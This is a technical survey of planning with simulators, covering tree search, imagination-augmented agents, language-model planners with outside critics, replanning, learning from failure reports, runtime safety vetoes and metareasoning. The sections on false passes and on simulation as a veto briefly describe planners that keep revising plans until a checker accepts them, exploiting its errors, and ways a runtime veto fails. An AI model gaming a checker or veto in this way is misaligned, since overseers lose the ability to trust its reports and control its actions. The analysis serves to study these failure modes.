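Tree search suits problems with a limited set of distinct actions and a simulator that can restart from any position. The simulator must also stay accurate over many steps, and the search can use a lot of simulated steps. In *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Weber, Racanière and colleagues ran a tree search with a value network on Sokoban, a puzzle game like the one above but with four boxes and four targets in a 10×10 grid. With a nearly perfect simulator, the search needed about 25,000 simulated steps per level to solve 87% of the levels and about 100,000 to solve 95%, while random search needed millions.

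### Simulation as advice

The methods above all turn each rollout into a score, so simulator errors directly affect the choice. Weber and colleagues instead proposed the Imagination-Augmented Agent, which passes its rollouts to a trained network that can learn how much to rely on them.

At each move, the agent simulates one rollout for each possible first action. A small policy, trained to imitate the agent, chooses the later actions in the rollout. A network called the *rollout encoder* then processes each rollout's predicted images and rewards, from the last step back to the first, and compresses them into a list of numbers. The agent's policy network picks the action using these lists, joined together, and the output of an ordinary network that receives only the real image. The encoder and the policy network are trained together, so the agent can learn how much to rely on each prediction,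 if at all.

*Agents that imagine and plan* (Pascanu, Weber and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that constantly faced new Sokoban levels and had only one attempt at each. It solved 85% of levels with five-step rollouts and more than 90% with fifteen-step rollouts. A standard agent without a simulator solved less than 60%, and a larger one solved 70%. Solving a level took about 50 moves, so five-step rollouts were far too short to reach the end, but they could show that a push would leave a box stuck against a wall.

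Weber and colleagues also tested whether the predictions themselves helped. They replaced the simulator with one that always returned the current image, which kept the network and the amount of computing the same, and the agent did far worse. In another test, they used a poor simulator that made boxes vanish or appear twice as a rollout went on, and the agent did about as well as before. An agent that had no encoder and chose actions by their predicted rewards and values did much worse with the poor simulator than with the good one.

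To solve 87% of levels, the agent used about 1,400 simulated steps per level, while the tree search used 25,000. But much of the computation had moved into training, which took hundreds of millions of real game frames. The encoder also learns the faults of one simulator, so it may not handle the faults of another. The agent never explicitly accepts or rejects a plan, so a person can't find out why it avoided a push by looking up which plan failed.

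### Language models that propose plans

On a website, an agent can click any link or type any text, so it can't list every possible action or find useful ones by choosing at random. A language model can propose a handful of sensible actions instead. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) credits two earlier systems, WebDreamer and WMA, with pioneering this kind of planning on websites that a language model simulates.

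Deng, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *SimuRA*, built a web-browsing agent that they have since renamed SiRA. Every part of it is a prompted language model, GPT-4o in the main tests. At each step, the agent works as follows:

1. An encoder summarizes the current page in words.
2. A planner samples 20 proposals, such as "refine search to direct flights", and merges those that mean the same.
3. A simulator predicts a summary of the page that each proposal would lead to.
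4. A critic judges the agent's progress in each predicted state 20 times, and the agent turns the verdicts into a score.
5. An actor translates the best proposal into a browser command.

Deng and colleagues compared this with a matched reactive agent, which had the same encoder, memory and actor but carried out its first proposal without simulation.

| Test | Reactive agent | With simulation |
|---|---|---|
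| FlightQA: 90 flight searches with three to eight requirements | 14.4% | 32.2% |
| FanOutQA: 100 questions that need information from several pages | 20.2% | 29.8% |
| WebArena: 100 tasks on copies of shops, forums and other sites | 19.0% | 23.0% |

The first two differences are statistically significant. The third is four tasks out of 100, and Deng and colleagues report no significance test for it. Part of the gain on FlightQA came from the agent with simulation getting stuck less often. It ended 19% of its runs by repeating the same action, compared with 44% for the reactive agent.

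The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from simulation, because SiRA had 20 proposals and a critic, whereas the reactive agent had one proposal and no critic. A fairer test would add an agent whose critic chooses among the 20 proposals without seeing predicted results. Deng and colleagues also tried the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini as reactive planners, which solved only 1.1% and 3.3% of the flight searches. They conclude on their project page, *SiRA*, that more internal computing is no substitute for explicit simulation, but two models that OpenAI has long since replaced are limited evidence for that. The prompts were also sensitive to the model, since SiRA did worse on FanOutQA with newer versions of GPT-4o.

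SiRA simulates only one step ahead, but a step like "refine search to direct flights" may take several clicks. Longer plans are risky when the simulator has to predict the contents of unseen pages. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) cut plans for highly uncertain web operations to at most two steps when preparing training data for a similar agent.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelWorld*, extended the approach to a tree. Their planner proposes a few actions, a simulator shows the results, and a verifier drops the poor branches. The planner then extends the remaining branches or stops, depending on whether it needs to look further. They tested this on ESI-Bench, where an agent explores a scene to answer questions about it. Their method beat an agent that explored without simulating in 26 of 28 categories. Accuracy rose from 58% to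 78% on partly hidden objects, but fell from 60% to 50% on judging whether one rigid object fits inside another.

For these tests, however, Chen and colleagues used the benchmark's own simulator, so the agent could see what was behind an obstacle before moving. A learned simulator would have had to predict what was there, and the question was often about the hidden object. The results show that comparing plans helps when the predictions are exact, but they don't show how much it would help with a learned simulator.

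A language model works best as the proposer when the possible actions are too varied to list and general knowledge rules out most of them. Each simulated step requires another call to a large model, which is slow, so it can compare only a few plans. However, it can use a description of why a plan failed to propose a different one, which a method that samples plans from a normal distribution can't do.

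### Replanning

An agent that replans carries out only the start of the winning plan, but it can use the rest as a starting point for the next search. Hansen and colleagues shift the previous plan forward by one step and search around it, so they need fewer rounds.

Replanning stops prediction errors from building up over the whole task, because each new rollout starts from a real percept. *Generalized Hidden Parameter MDPs Transferable Model-based RL in a Handful of Trials* (2020) gives this as the reason to prefer replanning with a learned simulator, since it copes better with a biased model and unexpected disturbances. But replanning requires a full search for every action, and it corrects a mistake only after the agent has made it. If a simulator puts the east wall of the puzzle room one column too far east, the robot may push the box into column 4 because it expects to be able to walk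 round the box. The next percept reveals the error, but the box is already stuck.

In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) measured how much replanning from real percepts helps. They ran twenty episodes of each of sixteen simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, such as opening a drawer or pushing an object. The agent's simulator was a small network that predicted latent vectors from V-JEPA 2.1, a newer version of the video model described earlier. The agent received an image of the finished task as its goal.

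At every step, the agent ran three rounds of the cross-entropy method, with 100 candidates and ten elites. A five-step plan had 40 numbers, because each step held two robot commands of four numbers. A plan's score was the smallest distance between the goal's vector and any vector predicted along the rollout. In some runs, the agent saw only the first image and then planned from its own predictions. In others, it saw the real result after every step.

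| Rollout length | Target | Real percepts | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | finished task | first only | 23% |
| 5 steps | finished task | every step | 30% |
| 30 steps | finished task | first only | 36% |
| 30 steps | finished task | every step | 52% |
| 30 steps, fewer candidates | finished task | every step | 47% |
| 5 steps | subgoal 5 steps ahead | every step | 76% |

Real percepts helped about twice as much with thirty-step rollouts as with five-step ones. The thirty-step planner used six times as much computing, but when Alrasheed and colleagues cut it to 17 candidates, so that it used about as much as the five-step planner, it still succeeded 47% of the time. This agent did better when it compared fewer, longer plans.

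### Why short rollouts miss distant targets

An expert needed between 16 and 53 steps to finish these tasks, so a five-step rollout always ended well before the goal. The planner had to pick the most promising of 100 unfinished plans using only the distance to the goal.

The same thing happens in the box puzzle. After the first push, the robot is at (2,2), the box is directly above the target, and the solution needs three more moves. Suppose the planner looks only two moves ahead and scores a plan by the final distance from the box to the target. Of the sixteen two-move plans, the four that begin with another push leave the box two squares away, so the planner avoids them. The other twelve leave the box where it is, so they tie. The robot wanders until it happens to step up to (2,3), from which two moves are enough. Replanning doesn't help, because the planner already has the exact positions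 of the robot, box and target, but looking three moves ahead would solve the puzzle at once.

Alrasheed and colleagues found the same kind of tie in the robot tasks. On one task, they compared the best score among the random candidates with the average score, where lower means closer to the target. The best score was about 40% lower than the average when the target was five steps away, at the end of the rollout, but only 3% lower when the target was twenty steps away.

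Distance can mislead a planner when the correct first move leads away from the goal. For example, a gripper may have to go around a handle before it can pull it. In a drawer-closing task with the target twenty steps ahead, about three quarters of random action sequences got a better five-step score than the expert's actions. *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics* (2026) gives a similar case with a wall between the agent and its goal. A planner that minimizes latent distance stops near the wall, while one that uses a measure of reachability goes through the doorway.

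A better simulator doesn't fix the failures on distant targets. Alrasheed and colleagues replaced their learned model with the exact simulator that ran the tasks, and scored plans by the true positions of the hand and the objects. With five-step rollouts, the agent succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps ahead and 41% when it was twenty. The learned model reached 40% at twenty steps, so almost none of the failure at that distance came from wrong predictions. A learned predictor with 81 times as many parameters didn't extend the useful range either. Testing ten times as many candidate plans didn't help on three tasks that the agent always failed.

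Long rollouts are one solution, as the table shows, although they take more computation and give errors more time to build up. Another is a V̂ that measures progress towards the goal instead of resemblance to it. This is difficult to achieve. With the scoring networks that Alrasheed and colleagues trained on demonstrations, the robot performed no better than it did with plain distance. SiRA takes another approach, using a critic that judges progress in words.

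Nearby subgoals helped most, raising success from 30% to 76% with the same short rollouts. But the subgoals came from an expert's recording of the same episode, with the objects in the same places. An agent with such a recording would have little need to plan. Alrasheed and colleagues say that finding subgoals without such recordings remains an open problem.

They also used the same kind of subgoals to test the simulator as a filter for a trained robot policy. The policy proposed eight action sequences, and the robot began executing the one the simulator predicted would come closest to the subgoal. Success on the sixteen tasks rose from 65% to 77% and didn't fall on any task. On variants of familiar tasks, it rose from 25% to 49%. On four tasks with new objects or movements, it rose only from 2.5% to 6.2%, because the policy seldom proposed anything that would have worked.

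## Using simulated failures to steer the planner

A filter that only accepts or rejects plans can't help if the planner never proposes a good one. That is why the filtered robot policy still failed most of the tasks with new objects or movements. To do better, the planner has to learn from each rejected plan. How much it can learn depends on the feedback it gets from the simulator and the checker.

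### What a failure can reveal

Suppose that the planner proposes *right, right, up, left* in the box puzzle. Here are five possible reports, from the least informative to the most:

| Failure signal | Report | Four-move plans ruled out, of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection | This plan failed. | 1 |
| Score | The box ended two squares from the target. | 1 |
| Failing step | The puzzle was lost after *right, right*. | 16 |
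| Cause | The box was against the east wall, and the target isn't. | 26 |
| General rule | A box is lost once it is against any wall that the target doesn't touch. | 35 |

A score rules out no more plans than a rejection does, but it lets the planner compare plans, which the cross-entropy method requires. Knowing the failing step lets the planner rule out every plan that begins with *right, right*. Knowing the cause lets it also rule out detours to the same dead end, such as *up, down, right, right*. With the general rule, it can also rule out plans that push the box against the north wall, and the rule still holds when the plans get longer or the target moves.

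The more informative reports are harder for the checker to produce. To name the failing step, the checker has to recognise that a position is hopeless two moves before the plan ends.

If the simulator could always identify the first move after which no four-move solution remains, the planner would keep the moves before it and replace that one. It would need at most 13 plans, and 7 on average, compared with an average of 128.5 for a planner that gets only rejections and never repeats a plan. Each extra move in the solution would add 1.5 plans to the average with this feedback, but would multiply the average by about four with only rejections. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) proves more generally that sufficiently informative feedback can make learning exponentially faster than rewards alone.

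### Finding and repairing the cause

HACKER, a program Gerald Sussman wrote at MIT in the early 1970s, planned how to stack blocks in a simulated world. It built a plan from a library of procedures, ran it in simulation, and matched any failure against a list of known kinds of bug. Suppose the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. If the program puts A on B first, it has to take A off again before it can move B. HACKER could recognise this kind of bug, swap the two steps, and store a rule that caught the same mistake in later plans.

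Swapping steps doesn't always work. If C starts on top of A and the program works on one goal at a time, it has to undo whichever goal it achieves first, A on B or B on C. The shortest plan puts C on the table, then B on C, then A on B, which requires switching between the two goals. Researchers still call this the Sussman anomaly.

Reid Simmons, also at MIT, developed a more general method in the 1980s, which he called *generate, test and debug*. In one geology problem, the program was given a cross-section of rock and had to find a sequence of events, such as deposits, tilting and erosion, that could have produced it. The program used rules of thumb to propose a sequence, then ran it in a simulator. If the result didn't match the cross-section, a debugger traced the mismatch back through the simulated causes to an underlying assumption, changed it, and tested the new sequence. In the box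 puzzle, the box reaches column 4 because the robot is directly west of it and moves right. A debugger could therefore change the direction of the move or bring the robot to another side of the box first. In the solution, the robot goes round to the square above the box.

*From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to plans written by a language model. In its example, two trucks cross a yard and a robot arm then unloads them. The model's first plan started the unloading while the trucks were still moving. A logical check caught this without simulation, because the plan contradicted a list of requirements that the model had also written. The corrected plan still sent the trucks along crossing routes at the same speed, so they would have met in the middle.

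If the software that works out the exact movements reported only that it had failed, the language model would have no basis for choosing whether to change the routes, the timing or the arm's job. Dai and colleagues extract the broken constraint and the tasks involved from the failure log and return them to the model. In this case, delaying one truck by 1.5 seconds would keep the trucks the required metre apart and still meet the 20-second deadline. With GPT-5 as the planner, the method produced workable plans that met the original request 87.9% of the time across seven scenarios.

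### Recording dead ends and counterexamples

A planner can also record what failed so that it never repeats the mistake. In *constraint search*, a program makes a series of choices that must fit together, such as times for a set of meetings. When it reaches a contradiction, a simple program reverses its latest choice, even if that choice had nothing to do with the problem. In 1977, Richard Stallman and Sussman introduced a better method for analysing electrical circuits. Their program worked out which choices had caused the contradiction and recorded that combination, now usually called a *nogood*. If there are ten choices with four options each, a nogood that involves only two of the choices rules out 65,536 of the about one million combinations.

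In *On-Board Simulator for Autonomy Enhancement in Robotic Space Missions*, Domínguez, Schwendner and Kirchner used a similar record for robots exploring rough ground. The planner chose an order in which to visit seven places, including the starting point, and treated every pair of places as connected by a passable path. An onboard simulator built the terrain from a processed aerial image and tested every path in both directions, since a robot may manage a slope one way but not the other. Successful paths got a cost of 1 and failed paths an infinite cost. The planner then searched only the paths that had worked.

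Each failed path rules out 120 of the 720 possible orders without changes to the planner's code. One place was unreachable for both robots, and the six-legged robot could reach two fewer places than the one with legged wheels. Domínguez and colleagues tested only simulated versions of the two robots and didn't measure how often the simulator's predictions were correct for real ground.

Sometimes the planner needs a program or policy that works in many situations. *Counterexample-guided synthesis*, which Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues introduced for writing programs in 2006, alternates between a proposer and a verifier. The proposer finds a candidate that works on a small set of examples. The verifier looks for a case where the candidate fails and adds that case to the set. For example, a policy might work in three rooms that all have the target at the far end of the row. The verifier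 finds the room with the target at (3,1), where a second push is fatal, and the next policy has to work in all four rooms. If the verifier can check every room and finds no failure, the policy is correct for all of them, provided that the simulator is correct too.

All these records make a wrong report do more harm. If the simulator wrongly rejects the correct four-move plan, the planner loses only that plan. If the simulator wrongly reports that the first push is fatal and the planner records this, the planner loses all 64 plans that start with *right*, and may also lose the solutions to similar puzzles. A planner that learns from a fallible simulator should therefore keep the evidence for each rule and be able to delete the rule.

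### Language models with outside critics

A language model can use a written explanation directly, without special debugging software. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, proposed a design built around this ability:

1. A language model proposes a plan.
2. Helper modules translate the plan into the formats that the critics need.
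3. Each critic checks one aspect, such as the order of actions, the timing or the budget. A critic can be a simulator.
4. A controller combines the critics' objections into one message, and the language model tries again.

The critics can reject a plan outright, report one error, list all the errors, or suggest a change. The system returns a plan only if every critic of correctness accepts it, so the plan is as reliable as those critics. Other critics, which may themselves be language models, can judge style. The system can find a solution only if the language model eventually proposes it.

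In Blocks World, a test where the planner stacks blocks, this design reached a success rate of 82% within 15 rounds. That fell to about 10% when the researchers replaced the names of objects and actions with misleading words, because the model seldom proposed anything sensible. Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models can't plan by themselves, partly because only about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, but the case for outside critics doesn't depend on that figure.

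Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested whether the content of the objections matters. GPT-4 had up to 15 rounds to solve each of 100 problems per task, and a checker that was always correct judged its answers. For comparison, they repeated the original prompt without any feedback until an answer passed.

| Task | One attempt | Rejection only | First error | All errors | Same prompt, up to 15 times | Same prompt, up to 25 times |
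|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 (arithmetic) | 5% | 36% | 38% | not tested | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 38% | 37% | 34% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocks World | 40% | 60% | 87% | 83% | 68% | 72% |
| Blocks World, misleading names | 4% | 10% | 8% | 6% | 9% | 14% |

Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from having enough guesses and a reliable checker. That fits three of the four tasks, but in ordinary Blocks World, telling the planner about the first error raised success from 60% to 87%, more than repeated guessing achieved. This is probably because a failed action suggests an obvious repair, such as clearing a block before moving it. In graph colouring, knowing that two connected points have the same colour doesn't show which one to change.

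An experiment in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) supports this explanation. Ray and Goyal gave two small models 50 text-adventure games and up to four attempts at each. With a bare error message, the better model won 28% of the games. When the message included the location of the failure and the rejected command, it won 36%. Adding a list of commands that would have been valid at that point raised this to 70%. The weaker model won 16%, 18% and 58% with the same three kinds of message. Putting the same information in ordinary prose instead of labelled fields made almost no difference.

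A list of valid commands also shows what is in the room, so part of the gain may come from the planner learning about the game rather than about its mistake. Still, a simulator can often produce such a list with little computation. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) describes a similar method that finds the first step where the model's reasoning goes wrong and looks up the right answer for that step.

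Feedback steers the planner towards whatever the checker measures, which may not be the real goal. In *MCP-Cosmos*, Ganapavarapu and Patel (2026) had agents plan sequences of software tool calls using simulated replies. They tested six combinations of agent and simulator on 24 tasks. In all six, 100% of the tool calls in the final plans ran successfully, compared with 78% for an agent that didn't simulate. But another language model, acting as judge, scored the simulating agents at 31–39% for fulfilling the task and the ordinary agent at 47%. The ordinary agent could react to real results, while the others had to carry out their plans without revising them, so their lower scores may be due more to the lack of replanning than to the simulation.

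### Teaching one model to imagine and reject

In the systems above, designers decide how the planner uses a failure. *Train an Imaginative Agent* (2026) presents Agima, which trains the planner to decide this itself. A single network with 14 billion parameters proposes a move, generates an image of the predicted result, and uses the image to choose what to do next.

The researchers first trained it on solutions from expert programs, which they turned into three kinds of training trace:

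- A *linear rollout* follows one plan, with an image after each move.
- *Counterfactual branching* follows one plan but stops at risky points to try a bad move. The trace shows the result, rejects the move and returns to the plan.
- *Forward thinking* simulates two longer plans from the same position, compares the outcomes and picks one.

After training only on linear rollouts of two-box Sokoban puzzles, Agima solved 40% of four-box puzzles while seeing the real board once every five moves. A version trained on the same puzzles without images solved 2%. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no task-specific training, solved 20%. When the agents saw only the starting position, Agima's success rate fell to 19%, and the version without images solved none.

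To test whether Agima used the images, the researchers replaced them as the agent planned. With blank grey images, success fell from 40% to 1%. With repeated copies of the last real image, it fell to zero. Perfect images raised success only from 40% to 43%, so errors in the predicted images explain few of the failures on this test. Prediction errors mattered much more in a version of Pacman, where perfect images raised success from 37% to 81%. Agima never saw blank images in training, so it might have failed with them partly because they were unfamiliar. But the separately trained version without images did no better, which suggests that the images helped.

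Training on comparisons gave mixed results. The researchers tested Agima on sets of 100 Sokoban puzzles. *Deadlock* puzzles contain pushes that cause harm several moves later, and *fork* puzzles contain choices that lead to dead ends. The agent saw only the starting position.

| Puzzle set | Linear rollout | Counterfactual branching | Forward thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock, 2 boxes | 22% | 30% | 60% |
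| Deadlock, 3 boxes | 39% | 39% | 48% |
| Deadlock, 4 boxes | 27% | 32% | 24% |
| Fork, 2 boxes | 87% | 84% | 93% |
| Fork, 3 boxes | 34% | 39% | 46% |
| Fork, 4 boxes | 22% | 32% | 22% |

Comparing whole plans helped most with two or three boxes, but trying single bad moves helped more with four. With 100 puzzles per set, differences of a few points could be chance. In Pacman, where the nearest food was often a trap, thinking ahead improved results on every set, in one case from 22% to 54%.

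The researchers then used reinforcement learning on puzzles with three boxes. The agent could run any number of simulations before submitting a plan, and its reward depended only on whether the plan worked. Training directly adjusted the text the model wrote, including its decisions about what to simulate, but not the images.

Before this training, the forward-thinking agent usually decided at the start to compare two plans, even if the first looked fine. On deadlock puzzles with three boxes, it wrote a second plan 83% of the time, but only 32% of those second plans followed a prediction that the first would fail. After the training, it wrote a second plan 22% of the time, and only when it had predicted that the first would fail. It sometimes wrote a third plan, although its training examples never included one. The researchers ran the rejected first plans, and on each of the four test sets,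 at least 95% of them failed.

Across the test sets with three and four boxes, success rose from 30% to 41%, while the average number of simulated moves fell from 28 to 22. The agent that tried single bad moves improved more, from 30% to 50%, and also used slightly fewer simulated moves. It learned to run more of its tests at points where a wrong move could make the puzzle unsolvable.

Agima was therefore reliable when it rejected a plan but not when it approved one. After training, the forward-thinking agent failed 59% of the test puzzles and wrote a second plan on about 31% of them, so on at least 28% it went ahead with a first plan that failed. An agent that replans only when it predicts a failure can't recover from the failures it doesn't predict.

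### When the failure signal is wrong

Even a simulator with low error rates can approve mostly bad plans if good plans are rare. Suppose that 2 of every 100 proposed plans are good, and that the simulator rejects 10% of good plans and passes 5% of bad ones. It then accepts 1.8 good plans and 4.9 bad ones on average, so only about 27% of accepted plans are good:

share good = g(1 − m) / [ g(1 − m) + (1 − g)f ]

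Here g is the share of proposals that are good, m is the share of good plans that the simulator wrongly rejects, and f is the share of bad plans that it wrongly passes. Changing one number at a time shows what matters:

| Change | Accepted plans that are good |
|---|---|
| None | 27% |
| Simulator never rejects a good plan | 29% |
| Simulator passes 1% of bad plans instead of 5% | 65% |
| 20 of every 100 proposals are good instead of 2 | 82% |
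| A second simulator, with the same error rates but independent errors, must also accept | 87% |

A better planner can help as much as a better simulator. Adding a second simulator helps a lot only if its mistakes differ from the first one's, which is unlikely if both learned from the same data.

An agent that acts on the first accepted plan has a 27% chance of success, however many plans it is willing to try. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same limit when language models write programs and incomplete tests check them. Weaker models also produced more wrong programs that passed the tests, so extra attempts couldn't make them match a much stronger model. When wrong answers were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025)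 reports that false passes are more common on harder mathematics problems, and that more sampling doesn't eliminate them.

Detailed feedback can make false passes more common. The 5% in the example is an average over ordinary bad plans, but a planner that keeps revising a plan until the simulator accepts it may exploit the simulator's errors instead of fixing the plan. Designers should therefore measure false passes on plans that have been through the whole loop, by running some of the accepted plans in the real environment or a more accurate simulator.

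False rejections can also sharply reduce a system's success rate. When Stechly and colleagues had GPT-4 check its own graph colourings, it rejected 96% of the correct ones. Success fell from 16% with a single attempt to 2% with self-checking, because the system discarded correct answers and went on to worse ones. GPT-4's written criticisms often mentioned connections that weren't in the graph, which could also steer the next attempt in the wrong direction.

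### Simulation as a veto

For safety, a designer may want a predicted failure to block a plan, whatever else the plan would achieve. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun proposed an agent that searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost. A world model predicts the results in a latent state, and a cost module rates them. Part of the cost comes from a trained critic, and another part is built in, so the agent can't change it by learning. All the parts are differentiable, so the agent can trace a high cost back to the actions that caused it and adjust them, much as Schmidhuber's controller did with predicted pain. LeCun has since argued for built-in *guardrail* costs that keep an agent within safe limits while it pursues a task.

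A plan can incur a guardrail penalty and still be chosen if its reward is large enough. If it earns 10 points for finishing a job and loses 8 for passing too close to a person, it still beats standing still. An infinite penalty, like the one Domínguez and colleagues gave to failed paths, rules out a plan whatever its reward. But a simulator that predicts probabilities gives almost every plan some small chance of harm, so vetoing any chance of harm would block almost every plan. The designer has to choose how likely harm must be before a plan is vetoed, such as one chance in a million.

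The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal that David Dalrymple and colleagues published in 2024 requires a world model, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of harm. Unlike a rollout, which tests one possible future, a proof covers every future that the model allows, including those that a random sample would probably miss.

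*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes a more limited veto for agents that use software tools. Before each tool call takes effect, the system tries it on a copy of its world model and checks the result against written rules. In one example, an agent obtains protected medical status for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, changes the cargo list and then orders the crossing. Each call looks acceptable on its own, and only the text of the cargo list mentions ammunition. The system blocks the crossing because it keeps a record of the protected status, tracks the aircraft's position and checks the text of the cargo list.

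Kekatos and colleagues found that in simulated missions, a planner that didn't know the rules broke them most of the time without the veto and never with it. Each refusal includes the rule and the evidence. The mission still reached an acceptable outcome in four out of five cases where the system refused an action. They also found that the protection fails when the agent has tools the system doesn't cover, or when someone forges the evidence.

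Those failures illustrate the main objection to the approach, that a veto is no better than the simulator and the specification behind it. A simulator that misplaces the east wall will let through the push that traps the box. If the specification covers only the box, the robot may knock over a lamp. Proving that a plan is safe doesn't help with either problem, because the proof applies only to the model. The objection is strongest for open-ended harms, such as the effects of a new chemical or a persuasive message, where nobody has a reliable simulator or an agreed definition of harm.

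The simulator can allow for uncertainty by predicting a range of possible outcomes and blocking the plan if any of them is unacceptable. In the box puzzle, if the east wall's position is uncertain, the simulator could block every push that might leave the box against it. This protects against known uncertainty, but it also blocks more good plans and doesn't protect against dangers missing from the model. The agent can also compare each real percept with the predicted range and hand control to a simple backup program when the percept falls outside that range. That works for a robot that can safely stop, but less well for an aircraft in flight.

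Another reply is that an imperfect veto is still much better than none. Suppose that 1% of proposed actions are harmful, and that the veto blocks 95% of those and 5% of harmless ones. Harmful actions then fall from 1% of the actions carried out to about 0.05%. But five out of six blocked actions are harmless, so operators may be tempted to switch the veto off. The 95% figure also assumes that the planner doesn't search for actions that the veto misses, but a planner that revises its plans until they pass is doing this, even if nobody intended it to.

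A veto therefore works best on a narrow task with known rules, an accurate simulator and a safe way to stop. Outside such tasks, it can reduce accidents, but calling the result "guaranteed" would be misleading. Even there, Dalrymple and colleagues' design usefully keeps the model and the specification separate from the planner, so people can inspect and correct them without retraining it.

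## Deciding when to simulate and when to act

Simulating takes time and computing power, and the simulator sometimes wrongly predicts that a good action will turn out badly. An agent therefore needs a rule for when to simulate. The standard rule is to keep simulating while the expected improvement in the decision outweighs the time and computing power required. Researchers call the study of such choices *metareasoning*. *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, is a classic work on the subject.

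### What a simulation is worth

Suppose that an action has a 20% chance of causing an irreversible loss of 10. Simulating it first costs 0.5 and reveals the danger in 90% of the dangerous cases, so the agent drops the action. In 10% of the safe cases, the simulation raises a false alarm, which costs 1 because the agent gives up a useful action. Compared with acting at once, the agent gains:

p·d·L − (1−p)·f·C − k = 1.8 − 0.08 − 0.5 = 1.22

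Here p is the chance of the loss, L its size, d the share of dangerous cases caught, f the false alarm rate, C the cost of a false alarm, and k the cost of simulating. Changing one number at a time shows when the agent would do better to act at once:

| Number | In the example | Acting at once is better if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the loss | 20% | below 6.6% |
| Size of the loss | 10 | below 3.2 |
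| Dangerous cases caught | 90% | below 29% |
| Cost of simulating | 0.5 | above 1.72 |
| Cost of a false alarm | 1 | above 16.25 |

If the agent could repair the damage at a loss of 2, simulating first would leave it 0.22 worse off on average, so it should just try the action. In the box puzzle, the robot can undo a wrong step by walking back, but it can't pull the box away from a wall after pushing it there. Its pushes are therefore worth simulating much more often than its steps.

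The false alarm rate isn't in the table because no value of it reverses the answer. Even a simulator that rejected every safe action would seem to gain 0.5 over acting at once, because the comparison leaves out a third option, dropping the action without simulating. Dropping it avoids an average loss of 2 and gives up an average benefit of 0.8, a gain of 1.2, so simulating is only 0.02 better than dropping. With the other numbers unchanged, the agent should act at once if the risk is below 6.6%, drop the action if it is above 21%, and simulate in between. Simulating helps most at a risk of about 9%, where acting and dropping are equally good.

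The rule also determines when to stop simulating. If the action passes the first simulation, the risk falls from 20% to 2.7%. That is below 6.6%, so the agent should act, even if a second simulation's mistakes would be independent of the first's.

However, an agent that considers only the next simulated step may stop simulating too early. In the box puzzle, for example, looking three moves ahead can reveal a solution when looking one or two ahead doesn't help. The first two steps are useful only if the agent also simulates the third, so it has to estimate the value of several steps together.

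### Learning when to simulate

An agent seldom knows the risk of an action or the error rates of its simulator, but it can learn from experience when simulating pays. Hamrick, Ballard and colleagues (2017), in *Metacontrol for Adaptive Imagination-Based Optimization*, trained an agent to do this in a spaceship game. The ship could fire its thrusters once and had to reach its mothership 11 time steps later, while the gravity of up to five planets bent its path. A controller proposed a thrust, and a *manager* network chose whether to fire or to simulate the proposal first. After each simulation, the controller could improve its proposal, up to ten times. Training adjusted the manager to minimize:

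total loss = task loss + τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_n

The task loss measures how far the ship ends up from its target, and each τ is the penalty for one simulation. The manager should therefore simulate again only if the expected reduction in task loss exceeds that penalty, as the rule above states.

With five planets, an agent that always fired immediately had an average task loss of 0.583. The lowest loss was 0.117 with a learned simulator and 0.068 with an exact one. With one or two planets, running more than two or three simulations hardly helped, but with four or five planets the agent needed at least five to eight. Any fixed number is therefore too high for easy scenes or too low for hard ones. The manager learned to simulate more in harder scenes. Compared with the best agent that ran a fixed number of simulations, its total loss was typically 11% lower when both used the learned simulator and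 15% lower when both used the exact one.

Hamrick and colleagues also let the manager choose between the good learned simulator and an unreliable one. It usually chose the good one, but only 9% of the trained versions beat the best agent with a fixed number of simulations. They attribute this partly to a training term that kept the manager's choices somewhat random, so it sometimes simulated even when the penalty for simulating was too high.

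*Learning model-based planning from scratch* (Pascanu, Li and colleagues, 2017) extended this approach to several actions in a row. In its version of the game, the ship could fire up to three times. The manager of the Imagination-based Planner also chose where each simulation started. It could start from the real state to test a different next action, or from the latest simulated state to look further ahead. An agent that could do both performed better than agents restricted to one.

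When Pascanu and colleagues increased the penalty for simulating, an agent that looked one step ahead simulated less and eventually stopped simulating altogether. Its task loss rose, which is the right tradeoff when the extra accuracy is worth less than the penalty. In a blog post about the work, the researchers add that when the penalty grew after every action, the agent simulated several actions at the start and then followed that plan. This saves computation, but the agent can no longer replan to correct for prediction errors.

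SR2AM, the language-model agent in *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning*, separates the decision to plan from the planning. At each turn, a *configurator* decides whether to make a new plan, continue the old one or act directly. If it asks for a plan, a planner writes down the current situation, the proposed actions and their predicted results. An actor then chooses a concrete action, such as a web search. The probability of an action a in situation s is:

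p(a | s) = Σ p(a | s, plan) · p(plan | s, decision) · p(decision | s)

The factors describe, from right to left, the configurator, the planner and the actor. The sum covers all possible decisions and plans. One language model fills all three roles and also serves as its own simulator.

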